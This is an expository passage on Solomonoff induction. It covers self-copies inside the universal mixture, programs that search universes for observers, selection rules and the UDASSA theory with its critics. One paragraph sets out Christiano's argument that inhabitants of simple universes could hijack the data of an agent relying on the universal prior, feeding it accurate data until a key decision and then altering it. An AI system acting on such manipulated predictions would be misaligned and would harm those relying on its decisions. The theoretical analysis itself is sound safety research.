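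This breaks down only at w = 1. The equation then becomes M(x) = M(x), which any function satisfies, so it determines no predictions. private_messaging described this situation, in which the outer induction relies entirely on an inner one that has no weights of its own. It cannot arise in M, because every other semimeasure in the mixture has a weight above zero, but it can if someone ranks theories without counting location bits. The search program then gets nearly all the weight, and it has no rule for dividing that weight among its universes.

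Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, calls M's membership in its own class very convenient and notes that most classes do not contain their mixtures. Coins with a fixed bias are a simple example. Take one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time, and give each a weight of 1/2. The mixture predicts heads with a probability of 50% on the first toss. If that toss is heads, the probability of heads on the next one is

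(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 82%.

No coin with a fixed bias behaves like this, so the mixture is not in the class even if the class includes every possible bias.

The class of computable probability measures also does not contain a universal mixture of its members, because by Putnam's argument such a mixture cannot be computable. Sterkenburg describes Levin's move from this class to the semimeasures as an escape from that argument, since some members of the larger class dominate every member of it, including themselves.

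Anyone who objects to a mixture that contains itself could therefore go back to the smaller class of computable measures. Sterkenburg points out that a mixture of all these measures also converges to the truth on every computable source, and that its predictions always add up to 1, unlike M's. However, no algorithm can list exactly the computable measures, so this mixture can't be approximated from below as M can. The mixture contains no copy of itself but has the same guarantee of convergence as M, so nested induction can't be what makes M succeed or fail as a predictor.

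### Copies that are not exact

Besides the copies that use U itself, M contains versions of Solomonoff induction that differ from M and can change its predictions.

Wood and colleagues' proof that the gap in M never closes uses a prefix that runs U on the rest of the input until it has written n bits, and then stops. The prefix must include a description of n, which takes K(n) bits. Up to the nth bit, the programs that begin with this prefix behave like an exact copy of U and keep a constant share of M. They then predict that the data have ended, and they all drop out if another bit arrives. Suppose the stopping instructions take 20 bits and the description of n takes 15 (both figures are invented). The group's share is then 2^(−35), so M assigns at least that much, about one part in 34 billion, to the possibility that the data end after exactly n bits.

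The more important case is a copy that uses another universal machine, V. Let v be the prefix that makes U behave like V, so that U(vp) = V(p), and let M_V be the universal prior defined by V. Programs beginning with v contribute 2^(−length(v)) · M_V(x) to M(x), by the same argument as for r. M_V(x) need not equal M(x), so these programs' share of M(x) can change as data arrive.

Suppose the stream so far is ten zeros. On U, "zeros forever" takes 10 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 20, while on V the lengths are swapped. Without V, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 0. If v is 10 bits long, then v followed by V's 10-bit program is a second 20-bit program on U for "ten zeros, then ones". This doubles the weight on a 1 and lowers the odds to about 512 to 1.

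Before the eleventh bit arrives, the V programs have about 0.1% of the weight. If the bit is a 0, their share falls to about one in a million. If the bit is a 1, their share rises to one half.

No data stream can eliminate a copy built on another universal machine, because the copy's share can't fall below a fixed minimum. Since V is universal, some prefix u makes it behave like U. M_V(x) is therefore at least 2^(−length(u)) · M(x), so the share of the V programs is always at least 2^(−(length(u) + length(v))). In the example, if u also has 10 bits, the minimum is 2^(−20), the one in a million that remained after the eleventh zero.

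Such a copy can do only limited harm. Measured by the losses in the first section, including the V programs raises M's total loss, compared with the predictions of all the other programs, by at most

−log2(1 − 2^(−length(v))) bits.

That is 1 bit if v is one bit long, about 0.0014 bits if it is ten bits long, and about 10^(−30) bits if it is a hundred bits long. These totals cover the whole future and hold for every data stream, computable or not.

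If the source is computable, the convergence bound also limits the errors of the inner induction alone. A source with a 1,000-bit description on U has a description of at most 1,000 + length(u) bits on V. With a u of 100 bits, the limit on M_V's expected total squared error is about 381, compared with 347 for M. Both predictors approach the true probabilities, so they also approach each other. Their expected total squared disagreement is at most twice the sum of the two limits, or about 1,460.

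Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, warns against overstating this agreement. He proves that for every universal machine there is another universal machine and a data stream on which their predictions never converge. Such a stream cannot be computable, because both machines succeed on all computable streams, and a computable random source produces one with probability zero. The result is therefore consistent with the bound, but it rules out the stronger claim that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering on every data stream.

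Two priors can also give nearly the same probability to the next bit but very different probabilities to the data as a whole. Sterkenburg gives the example of two universal priors that each assign a weight of 0.9 to a different computable stream. If the data come from the first prior's heavily weighted stream, that prior gives every initial part of the stream a probability of at least 0.9. Once the two streams have diverged, the second prior gives the same data a probability of at most 0.1. The ratio is at least 9 to 1 from then on, even though both priors soon predict each new bit with near certainty.

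Sterkenburg reports that Markus Müller imagined universal machines emulating one another at random and looked for the distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. Averaging over that distribution would have given a prior that didn't depend on any particular machine. Müller found that no such distribution exists and concluded that the dependence can't be completely eliminated.

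### One universe or all of them

The charge of induction inside induction therefore fails as an objection to M as a predictor. Exact copies of M don't affect its predictions, and inexact copies have a limited effect. This result requires the inner induction to weigh programs by the bits they take up on the input tape. A search program that selected observers by some other rule would not be a copy of M and could make quite different predictions.

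Reading the weights as a list of what exists raises a different problem. As in the bit budget for physics, the choice of machine can change the weight of "all universes" relative to "this universe", but no observation can. If the slow prefix is 1,000 bits long on U, the programs that begin with it have a 2^(−1,000) share of the weight.

If we build a variant of W that runs all the other programs whenever it reads a 1, the programs that generate every universe get half the weight. If a second variant reads ten bits at a time, they get 99.9%. W and both variants can have exactly the same prior. So two people could agree on every prediction and still be almost certain of opposite answers about whether other universes exist, if each took the answer from the program weights on their preferred machine.

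In his article on universal learning, Hutter accepts that identifying the true hypothesis is problematic when other hypotheses make the same predictions in the long run, but adds that the predictions can still be good. The slow prefix is an extreme case, because its programs agree with their direct counterparts from the first bit. M weighs programs that print the data, and a program's output never includes the other universes it computes along the way. Whether "all universes" is a better theory than "this universe" therefore depends on what one wants from a theory besides predictions. Someone who wants the shortest possible laws can still prefer the search program, while someone who wants a theory to contain only what its predictions need can prefer to run the one program directly.

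## A program that searches for observers and reports what they see

Exact copies of Solomonoff induction do not change M's predictions because they weight programs by the same bit counts as M. The program in private_messaging's objection does not have to use the same weights. It runs all theories of physics for a very long time and searches the results for observers. If observers are rare enough, finding them might take fewer bits than stating the laws of our universe. Whether it does depends on the length of the test for observers and on how many universes fail it.

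### The parts of the program

A program contributes to M(x) only if its output begins with x, so the search has to end by printing one observer's data. The obvious design has three parts:

- a search routine that lists all world programs and runs them;
- a test T that looks for observers in the output of a world program and reads out the data stream of any it finds;
- a number i that says which of these observers to report.

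Its length is length(search) + length(T) + length(i).

The program needs the number i to select one observer's data stream. If it instead printed the streams of all the observers it finds, one after another, its output would begin with the first observer's stream, and it would never reach the second if the first had no end. If it alternated between observers, its output would mix bits from different universes. Either output would begin with x only by chance, with a probability of about 2^(−1,000) for 1,000 bits of data.

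Nobody has written a test like T. Such a test could confirm that a universe contains an observer, because the observer would appear in the output after some finite time, but it couldn't always establish that a universe contains none. For any program p, we can build a world program that runs p without printing anything of interest and then, if p ever stops, simulates a universe with people in it. This world program contains observers if and only if p stops. A test that always gave the right answer in finite time would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

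As a result, the search can't number observers strictly by the length of their world programs, because it would have to wait for every shorter program to finish producing observers, and some may never produce any. A cut-off solves this. The search runs each program for N steps, where N is a huge number with a short description, such as 2^(2^100), and ignores any observer who appears later. The "very long time" in private_messaging's wording has the same effect.

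T also has to distinguish an observer from a record of one. A program that counts in binary eventually prints every finite string, including a complete description of any brain. If T only searched for a pattern of digits, this very short program would pass and would count as containing more observers than most real universes. T therefore has to be longer, because it must also check that each state of the supposed observer follows from the previous one by some law.

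### What the index costs

Suppose our world program has 40 bits, which is far too short for real physics but makes the counting easy. There are 2^41 − 1 programs of at most 40 bits, including the empty one. If each contains exactly one observer, our number on the list lies between 2^40 and 2^41, so i has 41 binary digits. Writing out the world program takes only 40 bits. As with the list of binary numbers, the address is at least as long as the program it points to, and the search routine and T add more bits.

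T shortens the index i when many programs fail the test. If only one program in 2^10 passes, ours is about the 2^31st observer found, and i has about 31 binary digits. Requiring a universe to contain observers then fixes ten bits of physics that i no longer has to specify.

In general, if one program in 2^b passes T, the index for a world program of l bits has about l + 1 − b digits. Setting aside the bits that any theory needs to locate its observer within the universe, the comparison is between

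length(search) + length(T) + l + 1 − b

for the search and l for a direct statement of the laws. **The search is shorter only if b is greater than the combined length of the search routine and T.**

The count assumes one observer per universe. If some 30-bit program generates 2^200 observers before the cut-off, every later universe on the list has an index of at least 200 bits. The search can avoid this by splitting i into two numbers, one for the universe among those that pass T and one for the observer within it. The count then applies to the first number, and a universe with many observers no longer lengthens the indices of the universes after it.

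A single simple universe with observers is enough to give an upper bound on b. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, makes a rough estimate for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu estimates that the rule contains about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and at most 2 for a way of reading out data. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, with a plausible range from 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is a guess, and nobody has shown that intelligent life could develop from such a small pattern.

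Sixteen bytes are 128 bits. Of all longer programs, one in 2^128 begins with these bits, and it runs the same universe if the machine never reads the rest. At least one program in 2^128 therefore passes T, so b is at most 128. Skipping programs with unread bits would raise this limit only slightly, because a marginally longer program can read the extra bits and place them in a distant corner of the grid. To gain anything, the search routine and T would together have to fit into 16 characters of text, which seems hopeless for a test that recognises observers. At the top of Xu's range they would have 1,000 characters, and it is less obvious whether they would fit.

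A search over a narrower range has better prospects. Suppose a program states the equations of known physics and searches only for the values of the roughly 20 measured constants. If observers can exist only when the first ten binary digits of every constant are right, then b is 200 within this range. Physicists who explain the constants by the requirements of life reason in a similar way. Their explanation shortens the theory only if T and the search together take fewer than 200 bits, but T doesn't have to mention observers. A test such as "the universe neither collapses nor goes blank for a long time" is much shorter than a test for observers and would exclude many values.

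### What a successful search would mean

Suppose the search did make the program shorter. Say the search routine and T take 500 bits, i takes 20, and the output begins with everything a physicist has ever recorded. (These figures are invented and very optimistic.) Our universe would then be among the first million or so that contain observers, and one could derive its laws from that fact and a 20-bit number, which would be one of the greatest discoveries in physics.

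New data could also refute this program, because it prints one definite next bit and, like any other program, drops out of the sum if a different bit arrives. Changing i to i + 1 would not rescue it, because that number belongs to another observer, whose data probably differ from x near the beginning. The first 2^20 observers have at most 2^20 different data streams, out of 2^100 possible streams of 100 bits, so the chance that any of them matches a random 100-bit stream is at most 2^(−80). The search program in the original objection fits every x only because it doesn't specify which observer to report.

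A program that searches for observers and prints the data of the i-th one it finds can't be much shorter than the shortest program for our universe, because a small change would make it print that observer's whole universe instead. It could be much shorter than the laws of physics as physicists now write them, but only if those laws have a much shorter statement that nobody has noticed.

### Coordinates or a description

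So far, all the bits in T have counted against the search, but an ordinary theory also has to locate an observer and may need a similar test to do so. In a LessWrong discussion of how Solomonoff induction treats theories with many observers, one commenter distinguished two ways to locate an observer. The extraction program can state a position in space and time, or it can describe what this kind of observer looks like, search the universe for everything that fits, and pick one from the list.

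Specifying an observer's location by coordinates takes about 338 bits. The observable universe is about 10^27 metres across and 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a position to within ten centimetres takes about 93 bits for each of the three dimensions, and a time to the nearest second takes another 59. The count based on Hutter's estimates used only 111 bits to number stars, planets and people, but it left out the instructions for recognising them. The description is therefore shorter than the coordinates only if those instructions fit into 227 bits, or about 28 characters. For a single universe, the coordinates look shorter.

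If an ordinary theory uses the description anyway, T appears in both programs and cancels. The search then has to save only as many bits as its own routine uses. If that routine takes 1,000 bits, as assumed in the earlier budget, the search still fails on Xu's 16-byte universe, where b is at most 128. If the simplest universe with observers takes 1,000 bytes, b could be as high as 8,000, and the search could give the shorter program.

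The commenter also noted that the coordinate method depends on how densely observers are spread through space, while the description method depends on what share of the observers who fit the description receive x. Suppose a universe contains about a thousand aliens for every human, and T recognises both. The number i that picks out one human is then about 10 bits longer than with a test for humans alone. The narrower test therefore shortens the program only if it takes fewer than 10 extra bits to state. Bostrom's question of who belongs in the sample becomes a trade-off between the length of T and the length of i. Since M sums over all programs, it includes every version of T, so nobody has to decide in advance which beings count as observers.

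The discussion started from a puzzle of Bostrom's in which two theories are equally simple but one implies a trillion times as many observers. The person who raised it reasoned that stating the number n takes log2(n) bits, which gives the n-th observer a weight of 1/n. The weights of the first trillion observers add up to about 28, so the larger theory would be favoured by 28 to 1.

Others found the mistake, which is that a number written in log2(n) bits doesn't mark where it ends, as every address on U's input tape must. In any code that marks where each number ends, the weights of all the numbers add up to at most 1, so extra observers can increase a theory's weight by at most a constant factor. If each of the trillion observers has a 40-bit number, their weights of 2^(−40) add up to about 0.9, which is nearly the weight of the single observer in the smaller theory. The same correction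 applies to the index i. The Elias delta code, a standard code that marks its own end, uses 51 bits for a number with 41 binary digits.

Another participant pointed out that coordinates behave in much the same way. One more bit in each of three dimensions covers eight times the volume, and so eight times as many observers if they are evenly spread. Someone else raised the possibility that the number of agents in a universe is undecidable, but did not expect it to be, at least in universes with some source of private random bits. They also noted that the comparison doesn't require one program to detect all the agents, because each program can find its own observer by its own makeshift method.

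### Choosing an observer at random

A defender of the search program could drop i and have the program pick the observer at random. The program then needs a rule that assigns each observer a probability. Different rules can give very different predictions, even for a collection of two universes.

Suppose that universes A and B both contain observers who have received x. Universe A has a 10-bit program, which prints x after 2^20 steps. The universe contains one such observer, who will receive a 0 next. Universe B has a 14-bit program, which prints x after 2^14 steps. The universe contains 99 such observers, who will all receive a 1 next. The first and third rules below give weights to universes and split each universe's weight evenly among its observers.

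| Selection rule | Probability that the next bit is a 1 |
|---|---|
| Weight by program length | 6% |
| Equal weight per observer | 99% |
| Weight by computing time (speed prior) | 20% |
| First found, shorter programs first | 0% |
| First found, with the FAST schedule | 100% |

Weighting by program length gives A 16 times the weight of B, because A's program is four bits shorter. Applying this rule to every world program, without T, reproduces M exactly, which is harmless. Adding T removes the universes without observers, so the remaining weights must be scaled up to sum to 1, which requires knowing their total. As with M itself, nobody can tell when an estimate of this total is nearly complete, because T can confirm that a universe has observers but not that it has none. The rule also doesn't specify how to divide a universe's weight among its observers. An even split is impossible if there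 are infinitely many, but weighting each observer by the length of its location bits works for any number.

**Equal weight per observer** extends Bostrom's self-sampling to all computable universes. It favours crowded universes, and with infinitely many observers it is undefined without a cut-off. The rule does not specify which cut-off to use, and the choice can determine the answer. For example, one universe might have a single observer at a time, who lives for one tick of the clock and has one successor, while in another the number of observers doubles at every tick. If we stop both after 100 ticks, the first has produced 100 observers and the second about 10^30, so a random observer is almost certainly in the second. If simulating one observer for one tick always takes the same number of computing steps, and we instead stop both simulations after the same number of steps, they have produced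 about equally many observers and the odds are even.

**Computing time.** Schmidhuber starts from the idea that whoever or whatever computes the universes has limited resources. He therefore requires that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute, even by the fastest method, should fall in proportion to 1/t. Each phase of his FAST schedule takes about twice as long as the one before, so each gets half the probability. The speed prior S that results has an equivalent definition as a game of chance:

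1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the machine has an allowance of 2^n steps.
2. Run the machine. Whenever it requests an input bit, toss the coin to supply one, and halve the allowance.
3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the allowance.

S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Each extra bit in a program divides its contribution to S by 4, because the coin has to land the right way and the allowance halves. Doubling the running time halves the contribution. A program of l bits that needs t steps therefore contributes about 2^(−2l)/t. This is 2^(−40) for universe A and 2^(−42) for universe B, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a 0. If B needed only 2^10 steps, the odds under S would be 4 to 1 in favour of a 1, but the odds under M would still be 16 to 1 in favour of a 0.

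True randomness has no fast program, so this prior leads Schmidhuber to expect that events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a short and fast algorithm that nobody has discovered. He thinks evidence for one may be lacking because nobody has looked systematically. Such an algorithm would be the short law of measurement outcomes that the critic of many-worlds wanted physicists to look for. The speed prior also gives a probability of at most 2^(−n) that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far, if later states take as long to compute as earlier ones. He concedes that this can't be verified. The prior gives an infinite future a probability of zero.

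His later paper *The New AI* emphasises that an algorithm can compute predictions from S to any desired accuracy, a practical advantage over M. But by Putnam's argument, an observer who relies on S gives up the guarantee of success in all computable universes. S does badly on the streams that take very long to compute.

The speed prior could also replace M as the method for weighing whole programs, which would penalize a search program for its extra running time. FAST gives a 40-bit world program about one step in 2^40, so a search that uses this schedule takes about 2^40 times as long to print x as the world program would on its own. The search program's weight falls by the same factor, in addition to the penalty for its length.

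**First found.** This rule reports whichever observer turns up first. It is the shortest rule because it needs no probabilities, but its result depends on the schedule. If the search takes programs in order of length, A comes first. FAST finds the observers of B in phase 28 (14 + 14) and the observer of A only in phase 30 (10 + 20), because B needs far fewer steps. Under either schedule, the rule gives one universe all the weight. If two observers turn up at the same step, the program needs another rule to choose between them, and if T never finds an observer, it prints nothing.

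In the example, the search considered only observers who had already received x. A real program that does this must have x built into T. It can then stop at the first observer with the right data and needs no index, but building in x lengthens T by about the number of bits needed to describe x. For a typical record of 1,000 measurements with even odds, that is nearly 1,000 bits. A program of about that length could simply contain the record and print it. Each new bit that arrives must also be added to the test, so leaving out the index gives no real saving.

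### Short rules and accurate rules

For a given selection rule R, let P(x) be the probability that R picks an observer whose data stream begins with x. The weight of the search program with this rule corresponds to a total of

length(search) + length(T) + length(R) + log2(1/P(x)) bits.

The first three terms are fixed, but the last grows with the data. In another invented example, one rule takes 20 bits to state and gives each new bit a probability of 1/2, while a second takes 60 bits and gives each bit that actually arrives a probability of 0.9. The first rule starts ahead by a factor of 2^40. The second gains log2(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, with every observation, so it takes the lead after 48 observations. After 1,000, it is ahead by a factor of about 2^808. A short rule wins in the long run only if it also gives the data a high probability. "First found" is the clearest example, because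 it gives almost every possible data stream a probability of zero.

Nobody has to choose among these rules before using M. As long as a rule and its search program together define a semimeasure that is computable from below, the combination is already in the mixture, with a weight that depends on its length. An equal split among infinitely many observers isn't in the mixture because it doesn't define any probabilities. Azhar and colleagues worried that freedom to choose the weights could rescue almost any theory. Here, a rule invented to fit the data gets less weight because it has to be long enough to contain the information about the data that picks out the right observer.

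### Inhabitants who choose the output

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that observers in some universes might take control of what the program reads, and Xu sets out his argument. Intelligent beings in a universe with a very short program could work out that someone elsewhere uses M to make decisions. They could then write data into places with short addresses, copying that person's data stream accurately until an important decision and then changing it to suit themselves. The change needs no extra bits, because it follows from their own plans. The main reply, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, is that these beings can't discover which output rule reads their universe, since the rule has no effect on anything they observe. However intelligent they are, their guesses can be no better than the prior distribution over such rules. Christiano answers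 that they can write to many places at once and ignore the rules they can't influence. He also thinks that a short rule is even less likely to read an ordinary camera, which nobody built with such rules in mind. His answer makes the danger harder to dismiss, but its size depends on how many bits each kind of output rule takes, and both sides have only rough guesses about that.

This argument doesn't need free location bits, so it is directed at M as Solomonoff defined it. A blind search needs the observer test T and the index i to find data in universes that weren't arranged to help the search. In Christiano's scenario, the inhabitants find the data themselves and leave the result at an address that is easy to specify, so the program needs neither T nor a long index. The program also makes definite predictions, which stay accurate for as long as the inhabitants want.

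## Proposals that weigh observers instead of worlds

A search program generates universes and then chooses an observer, and most of its difficulties come from the second step. In the late 1990s, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed merging the two steps by weighting each observer-moment directly, using the same rule that Solomonoff induction uses for data. He made the proposal on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. Hal Finney, a programmer who also wrote for the list, worked out the idea in a series of posts in 2005. Its followers call it UDASSA, and some later versions don't include a world.

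### Summing over programs

The name joins two assumptions, which Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, treats as a theory of what exists and a theory of what to expect. "UD" is the universal distribution, which weighs strings of bits as M does, except that a program counts only if it prints exactly the string in question and nothing more. For an observer-moment o, written out as such a string,

measure(o) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p that print o.

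"ASSA" is the absolute self-selection assumption, a relative of Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption. It is the assumption that you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted towards those with high measure. Finney writes, "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He concedes that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and he would compare only objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. Bostrom's difficulty about who belongs in the sample is less serious here, because excluding tables doesn't change the relative odds of being any one observer rather than another.

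Infinitely many programs print a given observer-moment. *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the measure of observers like us comes from two-part programs like Hutter's pairs (q, s), in which q generates a universe and s reads out one observer. Hutter looks for the shortest pair, whereas UDASSA adds up the contributions of all the pairs. If q has n bits and s has m bits, the pair adds 2^(−(n+m)) to the observer-moment's measure. If a universe contains two copies of you, and their positions take the same number of bits to specify, your experience has twice the measure it would have with one copy.

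### The interpretation program

Dai introduced s, which he called an interpretation program, to define what it means for a universe to contain an observer-moment. The atoms in a crystal vibrate in so many ways that some selection of their vibrations always matches the firing of the neurons in a given brain. If such a match were enough, every crystal would contain every possible experience, and a search program with too loose a test for observers would report all of them.

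Under Dai's rule, such a match requires a long s, because s has to specify which of the crystal's vibrations to read as the brain state. The crystal has no real connection with the brain, so this list is about as long as the brain state. Finney estimated that an observer-moment contains gigabytes of information or more. If it contains one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the crystal adds only about 2^(−8 billion) to the measure, no more than a program that contains the brain state and prints it.

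For a real brain, s can be much shorter. The program must specify where the brain is, how large it is, how its neurons are distributed, and what faint trace a firing neuron leaves in the smallest details of the simulated universe. Finney estimated that this would fit into 1,000 bits, including about 300 for the position. That seems optimistic, but even a million bits would be negligible compared with 8 billion.

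The search program doesn't change the relative weights of observer-moments here because, as in M, it contributes the same share of each one's measure. Making the search's test more permissive gives it no advantage either. It then finds observers in every crystal, so the index needed to pick one out becomes as long as the brain state.

Finney tentatively accepted some strange consequences. If a brain were twice as large in every direction, its position would take three fewer bits to state and its measure would be eight times as high. If a mind ran a thousand times as fast, each of its moments would last a thousandth as long and would take about ten more bits to locate. People who moved their minds onto tiny, fast computers might therefore lose most of their measure, which he compared to taking a large chance of dying.

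In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) also predicted that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, nor vastly more people in the entire future than today, and that the universe should not be much bigger than human beings need. The prediction about size is doubtful. As the example with 1,024 times as many planets showed, extra space does not lower an observer's weight if it contains copies of her in the same proportion. Even if it contains none, picking out the Sun takes only about 75 bits, and specifying a law that produced a single star might take more.

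### A universe with too many branches

Finney's estimate of 1,000 bits left out the bits needed to specify the observer's branch in a many-worlds universe. He guessed that an observer-moment might occupy about 2^(−2^100) of all the branches. A program that contained the observer-moment would then be far shorter than one that located it among the branches, and a many-worlds universe would contribute practically nothing to anyone's measure. He credits Dai with noticing this first.

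Finney offered several ways out but liked none of them much. Most branches might contain the same people, absurd as that sounds, or the set of branches might have some hidden structure that makes observers easy to find. Or many-worlds might be false and wavefunctions might collapse. But random outcomes would lengthen the world program instead, so he concluded that the apparent randomness would have to come from a short algorithm with a short starting value. A few bits set before the Big Bang would then determine everything in history, down to which sperm reached which egg.

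The problem is less serious than Finney feared, because the measure of an observer-moment is the sum of the weights of all the branches that contain it. Suppose 1,000 quantum events with even odds take place and only ten of them affect your brain. Each branch has a 1,000-bit address, but 2^990 branches contain your observer-moment, and their combined weight is 2^990 × 2^(−1,000) = 2^(−10). Only the ten events that affected your brain reduce the measure. Finney saw that s need not specify an exact branch, but he thought the remaining fraction would still be far too small.

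A counting argument suggests otherwise. Let s sample a branch by the Born rule, find a brain in it and print the brain's state as a string of 8 billion bits. There are 2^(8 billion) such strings, so those with a probability below 2^(−(8 billion + 20)) have a combined probability of at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Nearly every observer-moment that s prints therefore has a probability far above 2^(−2^100), where 2^100 is about 10^30. In the worst case, many-worlds does about as well as a program that lists the brain state bit by bit. If chance determined only one billion of the bits and the rest followed from the way brains work, many-worlds would have an advantage of about 7 billion bits, minus the lengths of q and s.

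This answer puts the Born rule into the extraction program, as Paul Christiano did in a 2011 post on UDASSA. He compared the Born rule, which samples by the square of the amplitude, with sampling by the amplitude itself. As the wavefunction changes, the total of the squares stays the same. Sampling by the amplitude needs an additional step to turn its values into probabilities, and it breaks down in an infinite universe. He therefore suspected that the Born rule is simpler, but admitted that this leaves it about as mysterious as any other law of physics.

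### Carlsmith's criticisms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA at length in 2021. He was open to Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning but doubted that it helps people reason about which observer they are.

Carlsmith questions whether a program divides neatly into a world program q and an extraction program s. Followers of UDASSA usually hold q fixed and ask how many more bits each observer needs. But the shortest program might use the same bits to describe the world and to locate the observer. In Carlsmith's example, s reads q as a set of coordinates and goes to the place they specify. Suppose q has 16,000 bits and the instruction to reuse it takes 30 (an invented figure). An observer at that place would need only 30 location bits, while observers at other places equally far away would typically need about 16,000.

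This is a fair criticism of arguments that compare extraction programs alone. It does not affect the definition of measure, which adds up whole programs however they work inside. The trick is also unlikely to favour any actual person, because almost all of space is empty and an address that nobody chose for its contents will almost certainly miss every observer. But the example makes free location bits harder to defend. If the same bits can specify both the laws and the location, there is no general way to count the bits for the laws while ignoring those for the location.

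Carlsmith's second complaint is that observers in easily described places get more weight. He calls this "soul magnetism" and imagines a million identical men named Joe in numbered white rooms. In his version of the universal distribution, each symbol of a program can be a 0, a 1 or an end mark, so each additional symbol divides the weight by three. The number 10 takes three more binary digits to write (1010) than the number 1, so a Joe who doesn't know his room should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

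He turns this into a bet. Someone wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and each time you don't remember the other waking. Room 2 takes one more digit, so you assign a probability of 75% to being in room 1. You then accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, because you expect to gain 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5. But you accept it both times, so you lose $40 in total.

Some inequality between rooms remains, although a defender can say that no real extraction program would use door numbers in this way. For example, a program could always read 20 bits as a room number, which gives a million rooms equal weight. But the sum also includes programs that specify room 1 in far fewer bits.

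The better defence is that infinitely many rooms cannot all have the same probability. Carlsmith regards this as the strongest reason to tolerate soul magnetism. Soul magnetism would also let an ordinary observer disregard Boltzmann brains because their addresses are long. He compares her to a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal beside a library of all possible books. The library also contains the play, but "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than one that locates the play on the shelves. If one used equal weights for finite worlds and unequal weights only for infinite ones, an observer would have to know which kind of world she lived in before she could compare any two rooms.

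Carlsmith's third criticism is that nobody knows what the shortest extraction programs are. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten identical people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails, and you are one of them. If s specifies a position in space, and all the positions take the same number of bits, each of the hundred possible people has the same weight and the probability of heads is 10%. If s instead picks someone at random from whoever exists, each outcome keeps its full weight and the probability is 50%. Carlsmith adds prime numbers, hats and singing pigeons to the example, any of which might allow a shorter program for picking someone out. We can't say what UDASSA implies even in this toy case without knowing the shortest programs for U.

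One response is to spread confidence over several plausible extraction programs. Carlsmith replies that this is no longer an approximate use of the theory. Someone who makes a quick Bayesian estimate after a negative medical test is doing a small version of the full calculation, whereas someone who guesses at extraction programs is guessing the result of a different calculation. Evidence helps somewhat, since programs that predict badly lose weight as observations accumulate, but it can't help with a coin that God tosses only once.

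### Dai's own doubts

Carlsmith reports that Dai has since rejected UDASSA. Dai had raised several problems with it, including that the universal distribution gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem. Finney concluded that someone should make the distribution the foundation of everything only if they are absolutely certain that no such device could exist.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Dai added that UDASSA weighs observer-moments but does not connect them into lives. Suppose someone copies you, and later copies the copy. Three people now exist, and UDASSA may well give them equal measure. But it doesn't determine whether you should have expected to remain the original with probability 1/3, because there are three people, or 1/2, because only the first copying involved you. A strict version of the theory has only a distribution over moments, so there is no such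 thing as remaining the original. M avoids this particular gap because it predicts the next bit of a continuing stream.

Dai also questioned Christiano's favourite application. Christiano imagined a mind running on a computer two atoms thick, which someone splits into two computers, each one atom thick. An extraction program can point to either layer of the thick computer, so the mind on it has twice the measure of a mind on a thin one. The split therefore leaves the total measure unchanged. Christiano liked this result because it means he doesn't have to say when during the split one mind becomes two.

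Dai asked whether the inhabitant of a thick computer should prefer to move to a thin one or to let a coin toss decide whether her simulation continues. UDASSA treats the two options as equally bad because both halve her measure, although she would never notice the move. Another reader replied that the extraction program s might locate the computer at an early time and then track it as it changes, in which case thinning the computer would barely reduce her measure. The answer depends on which extraction program is shortest, so this dispute is an instance of Carlsmith's third criticism.

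Dai considered treating measure as how much one cares about an observer-moment rather than how much it exists. But people's values need not be simple, so there would be no reason for their care to depend on program length. Carlsmith finds this reading no more attractive, because caring 27 times as much about the man in room 1 as about the man in room 10 looks to him like an odd form of prejudice.

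### Experiences without a world

Finney used the absolute self-selection assumption to extend Bostrom's sampling to observer-moments. Christiano gives the assumption a more radical meaning. He says that someone who applies Solomonoff induction to her own experiences will find that the simplest explanation is a lawful universe together with directions for finding her in it. People normally then conclude that this universe is real. Christiano leaves out that step and takes the probability distribution over experiences as basic. He says the weights apply only to what a subject experiences, not to worlds with a marked position in them, and he treats worlds as a means of computing those experiences.

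One reader objected that ten heads in a row have a shorter description than an irregular sequence such as HTTTTHTHTT, so this rule should make us see runs of heads more often than we do. Christiano answered that the same objection applies to Solomonoff induction but fails there, because many of the programs that fit our experience treat coin tosses as random. After a long irregular record, a program that switches to printing only heads needs an extra instruction to do so, as does a program in which the laws of physics suddenly change.

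If worlds are not ranked, the search program cannot rank first. It is one more way to compute an experience, and its description must also include the bits that locate that experience in its output. Christiano thinks trouble arises only when people use Solomonoff induction to decide what the universe contains and then ask which of its observers they are. His diagnosis also fits the brute-force objection, which depends on separating these two steps and counting description length only for the first.

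The drawback is that the theory no longer specifies whether a world exists beyond the experiences. Carlsmith complains that Christiano and Finney attach large metaphysical claims to the proposal with almost no argument, and that the calculations don't need them. He is right about the calculations, because an observer who believes in an external world can use the same weights and make the same predictions.

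### Solomonoff induction in reverse

Markus Müller, whose failed search for a machine-independent prior came up earlier, starts from the observer and tries to derive the external world. His 2020 paper *Law without law* makes a single postulate, that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. Solomonoff induction is normally a method for predicting an unknown process, but Müller treats it as the process itself.

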